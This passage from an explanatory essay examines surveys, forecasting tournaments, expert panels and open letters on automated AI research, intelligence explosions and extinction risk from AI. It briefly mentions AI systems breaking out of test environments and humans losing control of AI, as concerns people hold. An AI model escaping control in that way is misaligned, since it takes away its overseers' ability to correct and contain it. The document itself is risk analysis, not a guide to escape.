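However, the share of all AI researchers who see automated research as a severe risk could differ considerably from the 20 out of 25 found here. Even with a random sample of 25, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, and this sample was far from random. The team searched for people who had written about self-improving AI and recruited at a workshop on the subject. Some contacts came through MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, which also funded the study. This probably favoured people who take the idea seriously.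 The team also deliberately searched for dissenters, which would have pushed the other way by an unknown amount. Field and colleagues make no definitive claim about a consensus.

### What changed after the interviews

AI has advanced furthest in coding, the milestone that participants named most often. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. Hindustan Times reported that by June, Anthropic's latest systems had completed tasks in METR's tests that would take a person more than a working day. Eight hours is between two and three doublings above Participant 1's implied starting point, roughly on the schedule that participant had assumed. But tests of tasks that take people several days are hard to build, so it may be difficult to tell when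 AI can complete 40-hour tasks.

Field also lists top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the milestones passed since the interviews. Participant 1 had already cited AI's recent Olympiad results in their interview, so this milestone is not new evidence.

The evidence on whole research projects is more mixed. Anthropic gave AI agents the unsolved safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it in more than 800 hours of combined work, Business Standard reports. But that is about ten times as many hours as two people work in a normal week, and people had chosen the problem.

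In a harder test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade its work. The authors rejected both attempts. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the study, told MIT Technology Review that the AI's papers were "nowhere close to the mark" for a top conference. Two papers are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result fits many participants' view that AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing.

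In September, Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. This means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said people had for years used AI to help build the next generation of AI, and that experiments in having models train new ones had brought minor improvements rather than big creative leaps. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but people still set the research priorities, according to Fortune (2026).

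The most direct challenge to doubts about AI's creativity came from mathematics. In late November, thezvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. If the proof holds up, it will be hard to argue that AI contributes only routine work. But a person took part, and a computer can check a finished proof, whereas Participant 17 was worried about ideas whose value nobody can check in advance, which are common in AI research.

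The subject has also become more respectable in universities. The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues, has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as prominent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A year earlier, Participant 18 had said that such ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley but were risky to raise in academia.

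## Forecasting panels and the record of past forecasts

The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys and in Field's interviews gave their views without hearing one another's arguments, and most of their answers can't yet be judged right or wrong. Forecasting panels try to address both limitations. Their organisers question the same people more than once, ask for their reasons, often let them read other people's, and include questions that can be settled by a set date so that the answers can be scored later.

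Repeated rounds help because people who misread a question can correct their answers. Two people who still differ after reading each other's arguments probably disagree about AI rather than the wording. Scores help because they give readers a reason besides job titles to trust one forecaster over another. But a panel takes participants far more time than a survey, so it is usually smaller, and the people who agree to join may be unusual.

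### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, about half were superforecasters and half were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and similar subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate biological dangers, describes how it worked:

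1. Participants submitted their own forecasts.
2. They joined online groups of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and specialists with specialists.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the members debated again.
4. Participants submitted new forecasts.

Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for accuracy, it paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and who correctly predicted other participants' forecasts, a skill it calls "intersubjective accuracy".

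The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| A catastrophe from any cause kills more than 10% of humanity | 20% | 9% |

The experts' figure for AI is about eight times the superforecasters' figure, so reporting only one can make the tournament sound either alarming or reassuring. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes an estimate of "roughly a 3% chance" to the tournament's forecasters, but that figure came only from the experts.

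The two groups agreed more closely about how AI compares with other dangers. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, and experts put it at 0.55%, so both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to wipe out humanity.

The 3% is also not directly comparable with the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys. The surveys' general question included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and it had no time limit. The tournament question covered only extinction by 2100, so the same person could reasonably give it a lower probability.

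### Four months of argument

Neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's views in four months. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament.

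This would be puzzling if everyone had weighed the evidence impartially, since people who share evidence and respect one another's judgement should move closer to agreement. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is easier when no result will soon prove anyone wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

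Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk from every cause. This does not show that the lower estimates are better, because someone can predict other forecasters well without knowing what AI will do, and people with common opinions may find it easier to guess what others will say.

Some participants had more ordinary explanations, which suggest that better conversations might have changed more minds. Commenting on the institute's announcement, one blamed the format, saying that comment threads with long delays were a poor way to work through complicated disagreements. Another recalled waiting more than a week for replies, forgetting the details in the meantime, and never getting to know the dozen or so teammates, most of whom were anonymous.

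The experts were probably not typical of their fields either. Commenters point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also cite the tournament report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction from AI is common in that movement. Part of the gap between 3% and 0.38% may therefore reflect who signed up and stayed rather than what specialists know.

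In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller exercise to find out what was driving the disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the two groups that took part, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, so expertise doesn't always lead people to the higher estimate of risk.

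### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and a follow-up with the same sample produced one of the largest framing effects in this body of evidence. Respondents first answered in percentages. In the follow-up, they filled in the X in "1 in X" after seeing the odds of ten other events, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

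| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

The change of format made the first estimate 750,000 times smaller and the second 600,000 times smaller. In the new format, the median respondent thought human extinction this century was less likely than a random baby becoming president, and extinction from AI was a hundred times less likely than a person being killed by lightning.

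Neither set of answers looks like a considered forecast. People asked for a percentage are drawn to whole numbers between 1 and 99, and 1% already feels low. The lightning and newborn examples may have lowered the estimates by showing people very large values of X just before they chose their own. Because the follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, it can't separate the two effects. One commenter proposed a fairer test, in which some people would see the rare events written as percentages and others would see "1 in X" with more familiar examples.

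It is unclear how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect in the tournament because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could be enormous. If "1 in X" lowered researchers' answers only tenfold, the AI Impacts median of 5% would become 0.5%.

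AI Impacts asked its respondents for percentages, so this experiment is a reason not to read much into the difference between a median of 5% and one of 1%, and not to treat either as a measurement of the danger. The researchers' concern may still be sincere, since people can worry about something without having a precise number for it.

### What the monthly panel expects

In June 2025 the institute started a larger project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track what experts, superforecasters and the general public believe about AI and why. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

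In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. They then forecast the year, assuming that this will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

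The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would omit the 20% chance that the panel never agrees on it this century. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a rough combined forecast.

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily. These dates are approximate because the median answers to two questions don't have to come from the same person. They are later than the HLMI dates from the AI Impacts surveys of 2023 (2047) and 2024 (2042), although HLMI also covers physical work. Different people answered the two surveys, and a majority of the panel might take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

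AGI of this kind would not necessarily be the last invention in Good's sense. A system could beat nine in ten research chemists and still be worse than the best ones, who may be the most likely to invent something important. It could also fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job. A footnote in the institute's post describes a higher threshold, at which AI exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That would be much closer to Good's machine, but the institute reports the 2050 and 2047 dates with the lower threshold.

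Another question, closer to Good's idea, used a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is a level 8 "technology of the century", agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. A machine that took over inventing from people would presumably belong at level 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching that level by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups thought level 8 was the most likely.

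The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among people who took part both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the scale, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes were small, and 74% of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. But the superforecasters moved closer to the experts, which they had not done during four months of debate about extinction in 2022.

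In the panel's first three waves, answers also differed little between professions. The institute made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on a range of questions. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Individual experts disagreed much more. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

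This seems to conflict with Field's interviews, in which company researchers saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If staff at these leading companies think differently from the rest of industry, the industry average could easily hide the difference.

The panel has also addressed both readings of "last invention" more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* introduces questions about whether AI that improves AI could cause an explosion in capabilities. In another wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any cause and then as a direct result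 of AI.

The catastrophe question is more relevant to the second reading than a question about whether AI will be good for the country. But a disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, and they could go on inventing. The word "directly" may lead some panelists to exclude indirect routes, such as a nuclear war started because AI upset the balance of power. The question doesn't cover permanent disempowerment, since people could lose control of their future without mass deaths.

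### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute published the panel's first results in November 2025. The average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer.

But the 23% was a forecast of a vote share, and panelists had not given a probability for either scenario. The question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

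In an election, for example, a pollster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, two panelists could both answer 23% for the "rapid" scenario while holding different beliefs. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose it and that most will reject it. The other might see a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone chooses it, and otherwise expect no votes for it.

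The institute's original sentence reported a probability that the experts never gave. Readers pointed out the problem on an online forum, and within weeks the institute changed its wording. It now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

Readers also objected that the "slow" scenario was already demanding, a problem that new wording could not fix. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who expected much less had no better option. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who disagree that much about the present may mean very different things when they give the same answer about 2030.

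For the AGI question from spring 2026, panelists gave a probability, which avoids the main mistake. But the event they were forecasting is still a vote by the panel, so the 80% depends both on what they expect AI to do and on what they expect their colleagues to accept as AGI.

### A million deaths or everyone

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, contains much higher probabilities than the tournament does. For each of 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, participants spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. In two later rounds, in October and November 2025, they saw how everyone had answered, read anonymous reasons for those answers, and could revise their own. All three rounds were completed by 214 participants.

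The highest figure was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. On average, participants estimated a 21.5% chance that this risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments take no new precautions. The researchers compare this with forecasting tournaments in which estimates of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, the top of which is about one-sixtieth of the participants' average.

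Much of this difference may come from what each project counts as a catastrophe.

| Outcome | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" in the Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy |
| "Catastrophe" in the 2022 tournament | More than 800 million deaths |
| Human extinction | All 8 billion people |

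A million deaths would be a terrible disaster, but that is one in every 8,000 people. The COVID-19 pandemic killed several times as many without threatening human survival. The financial threshold is even further from extinction. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it during testing because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally serious.

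The researchers did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding up the 18 risks that scored above 10% would not give it, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The sample may also have raised the estimates. Participants scored only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people scored each one, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. Some participants had volunteered through a public form. The estimates fell when participants assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 9% for misaligned AI.

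Researchers often use the Delphi method to build consensus, but after three rounds the participants still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. When they each chose the three risks that concerned them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

### How past forecasts turned out

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to appear in the twentieth century, which proved too early. More recent forecasters have often expected advances in AI to come later than they did.

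By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to results that AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
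| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Something with an 8.6% chance should happen about once in every twelve cases, so a low probability isn't always a mistake when the event happens. But all four results were better than most forecasters had expected. The same advances in language models probably led to all four, so they don't count as four separate forecasting failures.

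The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have expected faster technological change in general, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

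Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it outperformed extending the trend.

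A different group forecast AI much more accurately. At the end of 2024 and start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year ahead in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most were relatively new to the field. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

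| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

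The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, even though this group expected faster progress than most people. This was partly because its starting value was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even with a more recent figure of $6.4 billion and the threefold growth that some of the more optimistic respondents expected, the forecast would have been about $19 billion, still far too low.

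The group also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median forecaster put it at 30%, and OpenAI raised the rating. But forecasters overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

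These forecasts were easier than the tournament's because they covered only one year, rather than about two or three. Respondents also saw recent scores, so they could extend an existing trend. Their success is good evidence that informed people can predict benchmark scores a year ahead, but much weaker evidence that they can predict AGI in 2050.

AI has already come close to reaching one of the monthly panel's own year-end forecasts. In spring 2026, experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year remaining, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

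The panel may also have been too cautious about mathematics. In its first results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Claude and Levent Alpoge reportedly completed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026. If the proof holds up, the forecast event will have happened 14 years before the deadline. That would count against the quarter of experts who gave 30% or less, though it would not make 60% a bad forecast.

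Together, the scores suggest that superforecasters and experts have both tended to underestimate recent AI progress, which is a reason to expect capabilities somewhat earlier than their median forecasts. But progress can also stall, as Good's example shows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that too few forecasts have resolved so far to test how well anyone's probabilities match reality.

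### What accuracy can reveal about extinction

The institute found no consistent relationship between how accurate the tournament's participants were on short-range questions and their long-term estimates of risk. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about extinction, everyone else could have adopted their estimate. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, and the correlations were all close to zero, with none statistically significant. Epoch AI's comparison had a similar result for timelines, since people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected it later.

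Scoring short-range forecasts can do little to settle the disagreement about extinction, partly because these forecasts mostly test what AI will be able to do, while extinction also depends on whether people can control it. Two forecasters could predict every benchmark score correctly and still disagree about whether a superintelligent system would follow human instructions. According to the report, the people in the tournament who were most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators. Their disagreement was largely about what would happen later.

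Time alone would not settle it either. Suppose a reader in 2022 thought the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally likely to be the right estimate of extinction from AI by 2100. If humanity survives, the experts will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters a 99.62% chance. The reader should then put the probability that the experts' estimate was the better one at

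0.97 / (0.97 + 0.9962) ≈ 49.3%

After almost 80 years, the reader's estimate would still be less than one percentage point from even odds. If AI did cause extinction, the experts' forecast would look much better, but it could not be scored because no one would have survived.

Forecasts of earlier events can be more informative than forecasts of extinction because people will be able to observe either outcome. For AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave a probability almost four times as high as superforecasters did. AI achieved it, and this result favoured the experts far more than 80 years of survival would favour the superforecasters. But the result was evidence about the pace of AI progress, so it should raise an estimate of extinction risk only for someone whose low estimate depended on slow progress.

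More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, superforecasters who thought humanity was safe because AGI was far away will need to reconsider, while those who expected people to keep AGI under control will have less reason to.

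## Signed statements and jointly written reports

People who organise a public statement write it first and then collect the names of those who accept it, whereas a survey records whatever answers people give. A long list of names can show that many people support a statement, so its exact wording matters.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but none from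 Meta, according to the organisers' post *Statement on AI Extinction*.

Anyone who signs the statement accepts that the risk is above zero and that governments should take it seriously, but doesn't have to believe much else. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster thought extinction from AI was very unlikely, but more likely than extinction from nuclear war. Someone with those estimates could honestly sign the statement.

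The press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", was bolder than the statement because it compared the size of the dangers, not just their priority. A smaller risk can deserve equal priority if people have neglected it, so the signatories didn't necessarily agree with the headline.

In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the text short in the hope of opening up discussion, because people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. Almost any worried person can sign so short a statement, which suits that purpose but makes it a poor measure of how worried the signatories are.

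### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked its signatories for much more. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project, according to the institute's website.

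The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) includes a paragraph of context listing concerns that range from "human economic obsolescence" to "potential human extinction". These two concerns are close to the two readings of "last invention". But the paragraph only reports that people have such concerns, and someone could sign the statement without sharing all of them.

A signer has to believe that scientists do not yet broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe. This is a modest claim about expert opinion, because scientists can fail to agree that something is safe without agreeing that it is deadly. A signer doesn't have to think superintelligence is near, since a person who expects it in 2150 could support a ban and give up little. Someone who sees a 30% chance of disaster might still refuse to sign because they think no government could enforce a ban.

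The text doesn't specify who would count as a scientist or how broad the consensus would have to be. News reports were even less precise. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) quotes a summary that says the ban would last until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable", but doesn't mention that scientists would have to agree. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) replaces superintelligence with AGI, which it describes as AI that can do many tasks better than humans, a description that arguably fits systems already on sale.

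AFP counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, and the institute's list of open letters has since shown 134,015. Even if the first 700 had all been AI researchers, they would be about half a percent of that total. The expert support comes from a few names near the top of the list, so the large total is evidence of public support.

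A signature doesn't oblige anyone to act, either. In March 2023 the same institute had circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

### Pacing the Frontier

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, all of whom worked at companies that build the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By early August, Willison (2026) was citing a total of 1,324 signatories.

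Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It makes a short argument:

1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that AI advances beyond people's ability to understand or control it.
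3. Society may need to buy time, but competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone.
4. The US government should therefore support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

The first point is about what the companies believe, so a signer could think the companies are wrong. The text contains no date or probability and doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence.

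The signatories also don't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately describes them as asking for help building tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the request in its headline and in its opening sentence, which says the signatories are urging the government to slow the pace of development.

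Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks its vagueness was deliberate and wise. In his view, the organisers asked only for preparation and left out the full extent of the danger so that people who disagree about what to do and how great the danger is could all sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, criticises the vagueness. He points to the phrase "address emerging risks", which the public may take to mean AI systems breaking out of test environments, while a signatory may mean machines replacing humanity.

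The signatories' own comments support both men's description. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list as it stood on launch day, includes comments from 70 signatories. A Meta employee thinks the most likely outcomes of AI are good. An Anthropic employee calls it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Another Anthropic employee doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. A Google researcher warns that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but would rather have a careful plan than a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) concludes that signing did not mean agreement.

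Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, whose warnings about the next decade appear at the start of this discussion, signed the same text as the optimist from Meta. The other 1,064 people on the list that day left no comment, so their reasons for signing are unknown.

In one comment, a security specialist at OpenAI writes that "AI could be the final great invention of humanity," which is very close to Good's phrase. He adds that international efforts will be needed to get it right. His comment fits either reading, since people could need to "get it right" to survive AI or to live well once it does the inventing.

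### The September 2026 paper

Co-authoring a paper normally commits a person to more than signing a letter does, because the text is longer and contains evidence that readers can check. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and that governments should prepare. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (*Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026).

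The authors are confident that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They are much less sure that an explosion would follow. They describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger one.

Their most striking figure is that a year of progress at today's pace could eventually take about five weeks. To calculate it, they assume that AI research is already fully automated and that neither computing power nor data holds it back. They then use the model of Good's loop described earlier, in which progress accelerates if r is above 1. Averaging estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

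4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

The estimates of r are very uncertain, however. An endnote gives 90% credible intervals (ranges with a 90% probability of containing the true value) of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three areas. Two of the three extend well below 1, where progress would slow down. The authors add that the estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, which may have inflated them, but that other gaps in the data could mean the true values are higher than estimated.

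They are just as open about the other obstacles:

- If experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible. Nobody knows whether they do.
- There are no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.
- There is no direct evidence on how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow things down.

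The paper also describes the effects on society as uncertain. AI might become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give people more time to respond. The paper mentions extinction briefly, as the most extreme possible result of people losing control. It is therefore much stronger evidence that prominent researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously than that they expect humanity to die out.

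Some of these hedges are missing from shorter versions. Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a summary for policymakers published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, keeps the word "preliminary" but omits the warning that the evidence is mixed. Policymakers are asked in the paper to "consider" limits on how fast capabilities can grow, but the summary lists a "speed limit" among the ways to meet an urgent priority.

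Journalists emphasised different parts of the paper. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, and Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, both take their headlines from the paper's last sentence, according to which the window may close once an intelligence explosion begins. Olson's headline replaces the intelligence explosion with AI starting to improve itself, which has arguably happened already. On the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, puts the five weeks in the headline and describes all 22 authors as top AI scientists. InfoCom does report that hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could prevent the explosion.

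### What the names can show

A signature is good evidence that a person is willing to be publicly associated with a text. The signatures on the 2023 statement usefully showed that concern about extinction was not confined to outsiders. "Pacing the Frontier" showed that senior people at competing companies would ask for the same thing. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed.

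Signatures are much worse at showing how many experts hold a view, because nobody counts those who declined. The letter's organisers did not publish how many people they asked, how many refused, or how many never heard of it. Mowshowitz notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its employees may have disagreed with the letter, worried about their employer's reaction, or simply not been invited. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, often called a "godfather" of AI alongside Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the September paper, but not whether anyone had asked him.

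The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the July letter with company headcounts to put it in perspective. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures from the evening of the launch.

| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
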